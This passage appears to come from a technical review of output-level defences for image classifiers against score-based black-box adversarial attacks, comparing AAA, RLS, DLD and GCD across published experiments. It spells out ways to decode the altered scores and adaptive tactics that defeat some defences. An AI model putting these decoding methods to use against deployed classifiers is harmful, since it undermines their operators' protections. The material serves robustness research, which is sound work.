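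AAA-linear reflects the true margin about the midpoint of its interval, so an attacker needs to know only the period to recover the true margin by applying the same formula again. With the default settings, this turns a returned margin of 2 back into 4, and 11.5 back into 6.5.

If the service does not use the default period, the attacker can measure it. As the true margin approaches zero, the margin returned by AAA-linear approaches $\tau$. The attacker can use binary search to find where the label flips between two images, then read the period from the scores next to the flip.

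The size of the margin that DLD returns reveals which of its two lines produced it. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell, and the jumps between lines make DLD look harder to reverse. But one property they list is that, within an interval, no value on the low line exceeds any value on the high line. With a period of 6 and $h = 0.3$, the low line produces returned margins from 0 to 1.8 in the first interval, and the high line produces those from 1.8 to 6.

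For a returned margin $m'$, let $b$ be the lower edge of its interval and $s = m' - b$. The true margin is

$$l = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{h\tau - s}{h} & \text{if } s < h\tau,\\[2ex] b + \dfrac{s - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } s \ge h\tau.\end{cases}$$

A returned margin of 0.6 gives $(1.8 - 0.6)/0.3 = 4$, and one of 4.39 gives $(4.39 - 1.8)/0.7 = 3.7$. These are the true margins in the earlier examples. The set $S$, which determines where DLD jumps, does not appear in the formula, so keeping it secret would not help.

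Random DLD is just as easy to reverse. At a true margin of 4 it returns either 0.6 or 4.6, and both decode to 4. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues describe a slower attack on this version. The attacker repeats a query until two different answers appear, takes the larger one, which must come from the high line, and minimises it. They give the expected number of queries as $1 + 1/(p(1-p))$, or 5 when $p$ is one half. The correct formula is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which gives 3. They recommend the deterministic version because it always gives the same answer, but they don't discuss decoding a single answer, which works on both versions.

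An attacker who decodes every reply can run the ordinary Square Attack on true margins. With full-precision scores, this would remove all the protection of DLD, and of AAA-linear without its calibration step. This does not contradict the DLD theorems, which cover only attackers who compare returned margins directly. A formula for the returned margin removes information only if it gives the same result for several different true margins, so the reversed margin in the earlier example removes none.

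### AAA-sine and the calibration step

AAA-sine returns the same margin for several different true margins. With the default settings, it returns 2.6 for true margins of 0.5, 3.12 and 5.33, so an attacker who receives 2.6 cannot recover the true margin from that one reply. Almost every returned margin below about 5.8 could have come from three true margins.

An attacker may be able to work out which true margin produced a returned margin by starting next to a label flip, where the true margin is close to zero, and changing the image in small steps. The sine curve has no jumps and its turning points are at known values, so the attacker can count the turning points the returned margin passes. This takes extra queries and fails if a step is too large, so AAA-sine hides more from an informed attacker than AAA-linear or DLD.

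Calibration also affects decoding. Chen and colleagues choose the returned logits by minimising the error in the designed margin plus five times the error in the top score. The solver can often satisfy both aims by adjusting the lower-ranked classes. When it cannot, the designed margin usually takes priority, except at small values.

Suppose AAA-linear is meant to turn a true margin of 5.5 into 0.5, while the calibrated top score is 0.95. A margin of 0.5 allows a top score of at most 0.62. Raising the margin to about 0.96 adds 0.46 to the first error but reduces the second by slightly more, because the top score can now reach 0.72. An exact solver would raise every designed margin below 0.96 to about that value. True margins between about 5.04 and 6 would then share one returned margin, and the attacker could no longer distinguish them. Chen and colleagues use an approximate solver, which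 adds smaller errors elsewhere.

### What RLS, DLD and GCD leave unchanged

RLS multiplies all the logits by a random factor $m$, which cancels when the attacker divides one logit difference by another. For the cat image with logits (5, 1, 0),

$$\frac{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_3)} = \frac{m(5-1)}{m(5-0)} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

The ratio is 0.8 whatever the factor, so the attacker needs only one query. If a change to the image lowers the cat logit to 4.5, the ratio falls to 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78, and the attacker correctly keeps the change. The ratio reaches zero exactly when cat and dog tie.

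This ratio is an imperfect guide, because lowering the fox logit from 0 to −1 would reduce it to 0.67 without bringing the image any closer to a label flip. In a model with many classes, the attacker could instead divide the margin by the standard deviation of all the logits, which hardly changes when one minor class does. The method needs at least three classes, because a two-class model has only one logit difference.

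Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and receives the scaled logits, but does not know the factor. In their appendices, they test averaging over as many as 100 queries per step, but they do not test ratios. Their formula for the altered scores implies that the factor cancels in a ratio.

DLD changes only the highest logit, so it leaves the differences between all the other logits intact. In the scores it returns for the cat image, the natural logarithm of 0.313/0.115 is still 1, the true difference between the dog and fox logits. A targeted attacker can therefore use accurate differences to raise the chosen class to second place, and encounters altered information only when trying to overtake the original class. Fu and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks.

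GCD has no simple inverse, because its output depends on the network's Jacobian, which the attacker does not have. But on ImageNet it alters only 20 of the 1,000 scores before dividing them all by their sum. Dividing by the sum does not change the ratios between the other 980 scores, so these ratios still give the exact differences between those classes' logits. This information is less useful than what DLD leaves, because the attacker does not know which classes are unaltered, and the altered ones probably include the classes that matter most.

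### How much rounding hides

Decoding works better when the service returns more digits, but three decimal places are often enough. Under AAA-linear, the rounded scores for the first cat image are (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), which give a returned margin of 2.00 and a decoded margin of 4.00. DLD's rounded scores also decode to 4.00, although decoding multiplies any error in the returned margin by 3.3 on the low line and 1.4 on the high line.

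AAA-linear can make rounded scores more informative. Suppose a two-class model has a true margin of 5. From undefended scores rounded to three decimals, an attacker can only place the margin between about 4.89 and 5.03. Without its calibration step, AAA-linear returns a margin of 1. The scores are then far from 0 and 1, so rounding matters less, and the attacker can decode the true margin to within about 0.003. Close to a label flip, AAA-linear instead makes rounded scores less informative, because it returns margins near 6. Just above a true margin of 6, it returns almost 12, and the scores round to 1.000 and 0.000.

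Rounding protects RLS much better. The attacker needs to see at least three scores. For the cat image, with scores rounded to three decimals, this works well only if the factor is below about 1. When factors are drawn between 0.5 and 10, only about one reply in 19 has a factor that low, so the attacker would have to repeat each query many times and discard most of the replies.

A wider range of factors has a similar effect even without deliberate rounding. Dashtbani and colleagues also test factors up to 1,000. For most of these factors, the fox score is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer stores it as zero. Only about 2% of replies would then reveal the ratio for the cat image. If the service returns the scaled logits themselves, as their threat model assumes, this loss does not occur and one reply is enough.

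## Experiments with standard attacks

An attacker has to suspect that scores have been altered before trying to decode them. In most published experiments, the attacker suspects nothing and runs a standard attack that treats the returned scores as true. These experiments measure how well a defence works against someone who downloads an attack and uses it unchanged.

The papers also test three defences that are not output-level. Input noise, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a little Gaussian noise to each image before the network classifies it. Feature noise (the Randomized Feature Defense of 2024) adds noise to the values in the network's intermediate layers. The noise strength needs tuning for each network, and Dashtbani and colleagues chose the strength that worked best against most of their attacks. Both kinds of noise make the scores that the attacker sees fluctuate, and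 both can change the predicted label. The third defence is adversarial training, which changes the network itself.

### AAA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet they used a WideResNet-50, 1,000 images (one per class) and a budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 2,500 queries per image.

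| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Input noise | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 94.78 | 87.02 | 91.05 | 94.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 0.09 | 67.44 | 49.15 | 80.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 0.04 | 66.79 | 47.82 | 76.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 3.95 | 75.85 | 64.34 | 83.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 12.24 | 81.01 | 68.19 | 85.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 41.03 | 76.25 | 41.65 | 78.36 |
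| ImageNet | No attack | 77.11 | 66.30 | 75.32 | 77.17 |
| ImageNet | Square Attack | 9.25 | 51.11 | 50.54 | 62.51 |
| ImageNet | SignHunter | 13.88 | 56.22 | 52.98 | 56.80 |
| ImageNet | SimBA | 20.90 | 47.60 | 63.27 | 67.14 |
| ImageNet | NES | 64.93 | 64.38 | 66.05 | 67.06 |
| ImageNet | Bandits | 65.77 | 63.98 | 61.38 | 70.53 |

AAA has the highest accuracy in every row, but its benefit varies widely. Against NES on ImageNet, it raises accuracy only from 64.93% to 67.06%. The attack was already weak, lowering the undefended network's accuracy by just 12 points. NES used 100 queries for each gradient estimate, so a budget of 2,500 queries allowed at most 25 steps. On a second ImageNet network, ResNeXt-101, input noise did slightly better than AAA against NES (69.30% vs. 68.51%).

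AAA has higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training in all ten rows with an attack, but adversarial training has the lower attack success rate in five of them: NES and Bandits on both datasets, and SignHunter on ImageNet. The two measures can give different rankings because the adversarially trained networks start with lower accuracy, so they can lose fewer images to the attack and still classify fewer correctly. Against SignHunter on ImageNet, the final accuracies are almost equal, but the attack succeeded on about 26% of the images that the AAA-defended network had classified correctly and only 15% of those that the adversarially trained network had.

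The query counts are consistent with AAA stalling the search. Under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy with AAA fell to 81.36% in the first 100 queries, and another 2,400 queries lowered it by less than one point. Over the same two stages, accuracy fell to 78.30% and then by another 11 points with adversarial training, and to 60.83% and then by another 12 points with input noise. Across five runs with different random seeds, accuracy with AAA after 2,500 queries averaged 81.00%, with a spread of only 0.25 points.

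AAA did well against targeted attacks too. With the same ℓ∞ budget, targeted Square Attack left accuracy at 91.62% with AAA and 2.84% without it. Under ℓ2 budgets, the protection weakened as the attacker was allowed larger changes:

| ℓ2 budget (CIFAR-10, Square Attack, 2,500 queries) | No defence | Input noise | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75 | 66.18 | 92.63 |
| 1.0 | 2.22 | 59.09 | 90.01 |
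| 1.5 | 0.31 | 46.52 | 82.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 33.35 | 72.99 |
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 20.47 | 63.46 |

The most damaging attack in these experiments was QueryNet, which trains three substitute networks to imitate the target and uses them to choose its queries. At ℓ∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the AAA-defended network to 50.01% accuracy in 100 queries and to 49.63% in 2,500. The undefended network fell to 0.03%, so AAA helped a great deal. Substitutes can evidently still learn something useful from altered scores, perhaps because the labels are correct.

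### RLS against five attacks

Dashtbani and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, allowing 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 12.75/255. Besides four of the attacks above, they ran ZO-signSGD, a gradient-estimation attack that moves each pixel value according to the sign of its estimated gradient. They tested RLS with its default range of factors (0.5 to 10) and a much wider one (0.5 to 1,000). "Logit noise" in the table is their version of Boundary Defense. The figures are now attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defender.

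| Network | Attack | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | Feature noise | Logit noise | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100 | 79.02 | 70.94 | 66.19 | 59.85 | 43.05 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 100 | 60.27 | 45.12 | 43.12 | 18.83 | 17.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 100 | 54.92 | 57.48 | 51.10 | 25.73 | 1.56 |
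| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | NES | 99.48 | 88.42 | 84.90 | 87.41 | 79.36 | 73.03 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ZO-signSGD | 94.56 | 75.54 | 76.70 | 79.61 | 64.22 | 65.36 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Square Attack | 100 | 75.45 | 77.52 | 87.78 | 59.55 | 48.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SignHunter | 100 | 52.18 | 57.97 | 76.45 | 24.47 | 21.41 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits | 99.60 | 53.34 | 67.53 | 82.29 | 54.21 | 27.54 |
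| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NES | 99.34 | 83.75 | 79.63 | 78.42 | 57.82 | 56.88 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ZO-signSGD | 79.18 | 67.58 | 68.27 | 71.45 | 51.81 | 48.47 |

RLS did better than the three kinds of noise in almost every case. An exception was Bandits on ImageNet, where RLS with the default range did about as well as input noise. Results were similar on two other CIFAR-10 networks. With the default range, Square Attack succeeded on 34.42% of images on VGG-16 and 58.74% on a WideResNet-28-10. The wider range reduced those rates to 21.56% and 41.38%.

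With random factors, NES still succeeded on 73% to 79% of the ResNet-18 images, more than Square Attack did. This is unexpected because gradient estimation depends on small differences between scores, so random factors should hurt it most, as they did with Bandits. NES probably held up because it averages 30 measurements for each estimate and then takes the step without checking whether the margin fell, so one unusually low factor cannot stall it as it can stall Square Attack.

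The effectiveness of RLS also depended on the norm. On ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, RLS reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.83% to 25.32% with the default range and to 9.65% with the wide one. RLS was much less effective against BruSLeAttack. When the attacker could change 10 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the success rate fell from 99.07% to 83.09% with the default range and to 54.05% with the wide one. When the attacker could change 30 pixels, the success rate was still 94.09% with the default range.

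Doubling the ℓ∞ budget to 25.5/255 removed most of the protection against Square Attack, which then succeeded on 93.78% of the CIFAR-10 images with the default range and 85.48% with the wide one. SignHunter's success rate with the wide range rose only from about 18% to 37%, compared with 100% without a defence.

Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that RLS outperforms AAA, but they compare the two using only the wide range. With that range, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 was 43.05% against RLS and 45.80% against AAA-sine, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 images. With the default range, Square Attack's success rate against RLS on ResNet-18 was 59.85%, and AAA-sine was the better defence on all four networks. Against SignHunter, RLS was clearly better with either range. SignHunter's success rate against AAA-sine was 32.61% on ResNet-18 and 41.00% on the ImageNet network.

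### GCD against its rivals

Javeri and colleagues also used 1,000 images per dataset and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but allowed fewer queries, 1,000 per image. The next table gives success rates in per cent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the ℓ2 budget was 1.0. RLS uses its default range, and AAA uses its sine form.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Logit noise | RLS | AAA-sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
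| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.38 | 80.52 | 64.09 | 47.31 | 43.41 | 30.71 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 98.97 | 66.49 | 38.83 | 21.06 | 32.09 | 14.53 |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.03 | 41.47 | 47.70 | 25.11 | 38.08 | 28.12 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.76 | 24.92 | 20.98 | 12.76 | 9.77 | 4.15 |
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.68 | 11.63 | 12.53 | 4.15 | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| BruSLeAttack, ℓ0 | 79.78 | 82.90 | 68.60 | 51.77 | 66.78 | 38.59 |

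GCD comes first in five of the six rows. Its 13-point lead over AAA-sine against ℓ∞ Square Attack is about six times the standard error for samples of this size, so sampling error does not explain it. RLS and AAA-sine each beat the other in three rows.

The defences rank differently on ImageNet. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 97.90% of images without a defence, 33.83% with GCD and 26.74% with AAA-sine. AAA-sine also did better than GCD against SignHunter (15.10% versus 21.44%) and ℓ2 Square Attack (10.90% versus 12.38%), while GCD remained ahead against Bandits, though only very slightly in the ℓ∞ case. On ResNet-50, AAA-sine had the lowest success rate under ℓ∞ Square Attack, 47.06%, and GCD led by two to three percentage points against ℓ∞ Bandits and SignHunter.

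One possible cause is the shortcut Javeri and colleagues take on ImageNet, where GCD optimises only 20 of the 1,000 scores. Testing GCD with all the scores, or on a CIFAR-10 transformer, would separate the shortcut's effect from the architecture's. GCD's narrow wins on ImageNet also came from changing the scores about twice as much as AAA-sine did.

### Boundary Defense, as proposed and as tested later

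Boundary Defense has the widest gap between a defence's original results and later ones. Aithal and Li claim that it reduces the attack success rate to almost zero on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the later tests, Square Attack succeeded against logit noise on 64% to 66% of images with ResNet-18, 84% to 88% with ResNet-50 and 95.48% with VGG-16.

These results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every way. Aithal and Li report targeted attacks in their main experiments, whereas the later papers use untargeted ones, which may never trigger the original noise. The later papers also give their poor ratings to logit noise, not the original design, so their figures are weak evidence of how that design would do against untargeted Square Attack.

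Aithal and Li tested their original claim on only 100 ImageNet images, running the score-based attacks (AutoZOOM, NES, SimBA and GenAttack) with default settings. If an attack fails on all 100 images, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. However, their main success rate counts any image that ends up in the target class, however much the attack changed it. This favours the attacker, so a success rate near zero is stronger evidence for the defence. They also found SimBA surprisingly immune to large noise on boundary images, so adding more noise does not reliably help.

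### Labels that flip early

Many of the attacks that still succeed against these defences need few queries. When Square Attack succeeded against GCD on CIFAR-10, it took an average of 11 queries. Against RLS with the wide range on ImageNet, it took an average of 14. With AAA-linear on CIFAR-10, nearly all the damage came in the first 100 queries.

Some of Square Attack's opening stripes and large early squares flip the label at once or move the image across a whole interval of AAA's margin curve. Altering the scores cannot prevent this, because the attacker only needs to see that the label has changed. This would explain why the protection depends so strongly on the perturbation budget. At ℓ∞ = 25.5/255, Square Attack succeeded on 85% of CIFAR-10 images against RLS with the wide range, and successful attacks took only 38 queries on average.

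Experiments that combine AAA with adversarial training provide further support. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced accuracy by 14 points with AAA alone and by 7 with both. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, accuracy was 73.72% with both, 63.46% with AAA alone and 25.19% with adversarial training alone. Random changes are less likely to succeed against a more robust network, and AAA then hinders the search that follows.

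### Comparing results across papers

Square Attack's success rate against AAA was about three times as high in one paper as in another. The figures of Chen and colleagues imply that it succeeded on about 15% of the images a WideResNet-28 had classified correctly, while Dashtbani and colleagues report 46.40% on a network of the same kind. The rate against input noise was also higher in the second paper, at 76% compared with about 46%, so AAA did better than input noise in both.

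Three settings changed between these two tests of AAA:

- The query budget rose from 2,500 to 10,000. This probably matters little, because in a table by Dashtbani and colleagues the success rate against AAA-sine rises only from 44.0% at 1,000 queries to 46.21% at 10,000.
- The sine form replaced the linear one, which Chen and colleagues had shown to be weak against changed tactics. In their own test with 100 queries, the two forms were only three points apart. The period also fell from 6 to 4, and they had found that longer periods protect better.
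- The perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 12.75/255. Given how sharply results vary with this budget, it is the most likely main cause.

The figures are closer when the settings match. In the same table, the success rates at 1,000 queries are 44.0% for AAA-sine, 51.30% for RLS with the default range and 62.20% for logit noise. Javeri and colleagues report 43.41%, 47.31% and 64.09%, respectively, for Square Attack on ResNet-18. The table does not specify the attack or the network, but its 10,000-query figures are close to those for Square Attack on ResNet-18.

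The GCD paper's test of RLS agrees with the paper that introduced RLS, but it is not an independent replication. Both groups work at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers.

Within one paper, success rates for the same attack and defence can differ by as much as the gap between two defences. In the main results of Dashtbani and colleagues, Square Attack succeeds on 59.85% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against RLS with the default range. Another of their tables gives 69.3% on all 10,000 test images for the same attack, type of network, budgets and range. With the wide range, the two figures are 43.05% and 53.0%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, far too small to explain either difference. A lead of a few points for one defence over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless both figures come from the same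 run.

The ranking also depends on the settings used for rival defences. Javeri and colleagues test RLS only with its default range, although the wide range is stronger against most attacks. In the 1,000-query figures above, the wide range improves on the default by about seven points, which would narrow but not eliminate GCD's 17-point lead over RLS under Square Attack. They also run AAA-sine with a "deviation" of 0.5. This appears to be the strength that Chen and colleagues set to 0.7, so AAA might have done better at its original settings.

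Favourable results carry more weight when they come from a rival's experiments, because developers have reason to choose settings that suit their own defence. AAA has the best support of this kind. Dashtbani's group, Javeri's group, and Fu and colleagues each compared it with their own defence and found that it greatly reduced the success of the standard Square Attack. The figures above for GCD come only from its developers.

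## Experiments with attacks adapted to the defence

Square Attack keeps a new image only if its returned margin is the lowest so far. An attacker who suspects the returned margins are misleading can change only this rule. The papers on output-level defences test three changes: averaging several replies for each image, looking for higher margins when the search for lower ones stalls, and sometimes keeping an image whose returned margin is worse.

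### Averaging repeated queries

A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every query gives a different reply each time. The attacker can send the same image several times and average the replies, which cancels much of the randomness. This is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients this way to defeat a defence that randomly resized images.

The cost depends on how small a change the attacker needs to see. Suppose the defence adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The margin is the difference between two logits, so its noise has a variance of 2. Averaging $n$ replies reduces the variance to $2/n$, and subtracting the averages for two images doubles it to $4/n$. The noise in the comparison therefore has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$, which equals a true change of $\delta$ in the margin when

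$$n = \frac{4}{\delta^2}.$$

For a change of 0.1, $n$ is 400, so the attacker needs 400 replies for each of the two images to order them correctly about 84% of the time. For the cat image, whose margin fell from 4 to 3.5, 16 replies per image give the same reliability. An attacker can save queries by storing the average for the current image, but if each new candidate takes 400 queries, a budget of 10,000 covers only 24 candidates.

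RLS multiplies the margin by a random factor, so its noise shrinks along with the margin. With factors between 0.5 and 10, an attacker who averages returned margins needs about 850 replies per image to tell a true margin of 4 from 3.9, but only about 50 to tell 1 from 0.9. The attacker therefore needs fewer replies as the attack approaches a label flip.

Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to Square Attack and ran it against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ = 0.05. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the first three columns, they used 2,000 images and allowed 1,000 steps per image, so averaging ten replies per step took up to 10,000 queries per image. The last three columns come from a separate experiment on 1,000 images.

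| Defence | 1 reply | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (0.01) | 56.76 | 77.36 | 82.70 | 96.97 | 92.79 | 83.69 |
| Input noise (0.02) | 57.01 | 67.19 | 74.17 | 94.94 | 91.38 | 84.92 |
| Logit noise | 56.51 | 66.41 | 69.91 | 87.18 | 88.94 | 84.36 |
| Feature noise | 58.90 | 66.81 | 71.59 | 84.89 | 86.57 | 83.85 |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48 | 50.50 | 55.48 | 62.45 | 72.20 | 74.07 |
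| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34 | 41.22 | 42.53 | 75.73 | 70.13 | 73.24 |

Averaging ten replies raised the success rate against every defence but used ten times as many queries. The plain attack does about as well if it uses those queries for more steps. Against RLS with the default range, it succeeded on 59.85% of images with 10,000 queries and no averaging, compared with 55.48% with averaging. A little averaging therefore seems to have no clear benefit for an attacker with a fixed number of queries.

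With up to ten replies, the wide range of factors held up much better than the default. This attack probably averaged probabilities, which makes the range matter a great deal, because large factors push the top probability so close to 1 that only replies with small factors contribute much to the average. A factor below 2 comes up about once in six replies with the default range and once in 670 with the wide one. The range should hardly matter to an attacker who averages margins, since telling a margin of 4 from one of 3.9 would take about 1,040 replies with the wide range and 850 with the default.

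By that reasoning, 25 replies should not help much against the wide range either, but the success rate rises from 42.53% to 75.73%. The two experiments probably differed in some other setting, so the six columns do not form a single series.

The last column also shows the limits of averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues state a budget of 10,000 queries for all their evaluations, which leaves 100 steps if every image takes 100 queries. The attack then succeeds about equally often against all four noise defences, on 83.69% to 84.92% of images, and less often against each than with 25 replies. The shortage of steps probably now limits the attack more than the remaining noise does. RLS is still about ten points better than these four, but the attack succeeds against it on nearly three quarters of the images.

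Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argue that the extra queries make the attack more expensive and easier to detect. If the service returns full-precision scores, averaging the replies to repeated queries is a slow way to attack RLS, because the random factor cancels in a ratio that the attacker can compute from a single reply.

### Reversing direction when progress stops

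Averaging repeated queries does not help against AAA, because AAA always returns the same output for a given input. But an attacker who knows that AAA reverses the margin can search for inputs with higher returned margins instead of lower ones.

Chen and colleagues tested this themselves with two variants of Square Attack, one that searched in the opposite direction and one that searched in both directions. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network after 100 queries per image.

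| Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.38 | 81.36 | 78.34 |
| Both directions | 57.09 | 62.91 | 76.69 |
| Opposite direction | 94.78 | 57.31 | 76.41 |

When attackers reversed the search, AAA-linear lost 24 points and AAA-sine lost only two. Chen and colleagues concluded that the sine form could mislead attackers whether or not they reversed the search.

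The test was too short to support that conclusion. It also seems to have understated how well the opposite search works. On the undefended network, accuracy stayed at its pre-attack value of exactly 94.78%, although some of Square Attack's random starting stripes should have flipped a label. A flipped label gives a negative margin, so an attacker who accepts only higher margins would discard the misclassified image. A real attacker would notice the wrong label and stop.

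Against AAA-sine, an attacker has to change direction more than once. With the default settings, once the search for lower returned margins is stuck at a true margin of about 4.28, the attacker can switch to searching for higher returned margins. This can bring the true margin down to 1.72, where the returned margin peaks at 5.81. The attacker then has to search for lower returned margins again, because from that point both margins fall together until the label flips.

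The Pendulum attack by Dashtbani and colleagues automates this. The attacker minimises the returned margin until $k$ steps in a row bring no improvement, then maximises it until another $k$ steps in a row fail, and keeps alternating. The attacker does not need to know the curve's shape or turning points.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of 10,000 queries, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 74.88% with $k = 5$ and to 81.42% with $k = 10$. But successful attacks took 2,370 and 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the standard attack. One likely reason is that the returned margin rises on both sides of the point where the search gets stuck. An attacker looking for higher margins can just as well move back towards the original image, and most random changes to an already improved image probably lead that way.

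Fu and colleagues tested nearly the same tactic on ImageNet, with 2,500 queries, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a reversal of direction after 23 failures. On RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, reversal reduced the accuracy of AAA-sine from 61.7% to 41.5% and that of AAA-linear from 79.9% to 17.5%. On MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with a transformer, AAA-linear was hardly better than no defence against this tactic, with an accuracy of 40.6% compared with 39.1%.

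The three papers' results for AAA-sine are consistent, given their different query budgets. Reversal flipped about 2% more of the images at 100 queries, 14% to 20% more at 2,500, and 36% more at 10,000. The networks and perturbation budgets also differ, so the query budget may not explain the whole trend. Still, Chen and colleagues stopped their test long before a typical Pendulum attack would have succeeded.

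### Sometimes accepting a worse image

DLD jumps between a rising line and a falling one, so reversal alone should not defeat it. For a stronger test, Fu and colleagues added two tactics that sometimes accept an image with a higher returned margin, to try to escape points where a greedy search gets stuck.

In the first, which they call "explore", the attacker accepts every image that looks better and half of those that look worse. The second is simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method. The attacker accepts an image whose returned margin is higher by $\Delta$ with probability

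$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% after each round. If the attacker accepts nothing for 20 rounds in a row, the temperature returns to 25.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images that the undefended network classified correctly. Input noise has a strength of 0.02.

| Network | Tactic | No defence | Input noise | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
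|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | Reversal | 5.9 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | Explore | 36.4 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| WideResNet-50 | Annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | Standard | 3.1 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| RegNet-Y | Reversal | 6.9 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 77.7 |
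| RegNet-Y | Explore | 32.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| RegNet-Y | Annealing | 61.5 | 58.4 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | Standard | 15.1 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| MaxViT-T | Reversal | 39.1 | 76.3 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 90.9 |
| MaxViT-T | Explore | 56.7 | 73.6 | 78.7 | 89.6 | 84.2 |
| MaxViT-T | Annealing | 78.0 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

Reversal made almost no difference to DLD, as Fu and colleagues intended. DLD is the best defence on all three networks when judged by lowest accuracy across the four tactics. On WideResNet-50, its lowest accuracy is 60.9%, compared with 53.1% for input noise, 36.8% for AAA-sine and 22.2% for AAA-linear.

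All of DLD's minimums come from annealing, which is a poor attack. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. The settings explain much of this. At a temperature of 25, the attacker accepts an image that looks worse by one unit of margin 96% of the time. That probability stays above one half for about 950 rounds, well over a third of the budget, even if the temperature never resets. During these rounds the attacker moves almost at random while the squares get smaller.

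An attack that makes little use of the scores works about equally well whether or not they are true. Under annealing, accuracy with DLD is only three to five points higher than with no defence. With an ℓ2 budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, the difference disappears, and MaxViT-T keeps 81.6% accuracy without a defence and 81.5% with DLD. Fu and colleagues also found that changing the pattern of jumps in DLD had little effect on accuracy under annealing, which fits the explanation that annealing makes little use of the scores.

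The result can be read in DLD's favour, because none of the three tactics that make real use of the returned margin did better against DLD than this near-random search. The results for the explore tactic are more informative, because it does benefit from true scores. It left WideResNet-50 at 36.4% without a defence and at 64.8% with DLD, so DLD's altered scores removed much of the information the attacker could use.

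The minimum over four tactics is useful because each tactic can only reveal weaknesses. A low figure proves that an attack works, and this was enough to refute the claim that AAA-sine withstands adaptive attackers. A high figure shows only that these four tactics failed. Fu and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that DLD outperforms earlier defences "even under worst-case adaptive attacks". There are several reasons to doubt that 60.9% is close to the worst case:

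- All four tactics use the returned margin as it stands. None of them computes a different quantity from the scores, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend when the obvious loss is misleading. An attacker who decoded DLD's full-precision replies could run the standard attack on true margins, which left the undefended network at 1.6%.
- An attacker can try all four tactics on every image. On WideResNet-50 they flipped 27.7%, 28.1%, 35.2% and 39.1% of the images. If these were mostly the same images, the combined accuracy would be near 60.9%, but the totals alone would also allow it to be zero.
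- Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack. They report that Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in initial tests to give meaningful results, but a method that is weak on an undefended model could still suit a particular defence.

Each experiment ran once, with one random seed. The sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the small differences between DLD and AAA-linear under annealing mean little. The evidence that DLD outperforms AAA-linear comes entirely from the reversal results, where the difference is too large to be chance.

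Fu and colleagues also describe the result as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Their figures for WideResNet-50 and RegNet-Y do not quite fit. A defender facing annealing would do one or two points better by switching to AAA-linear, after which the attacker would switch to reversal. The table supports a more cautious reason to choose DLD, which is that its worst result is better than the worst result of any other defence tested.

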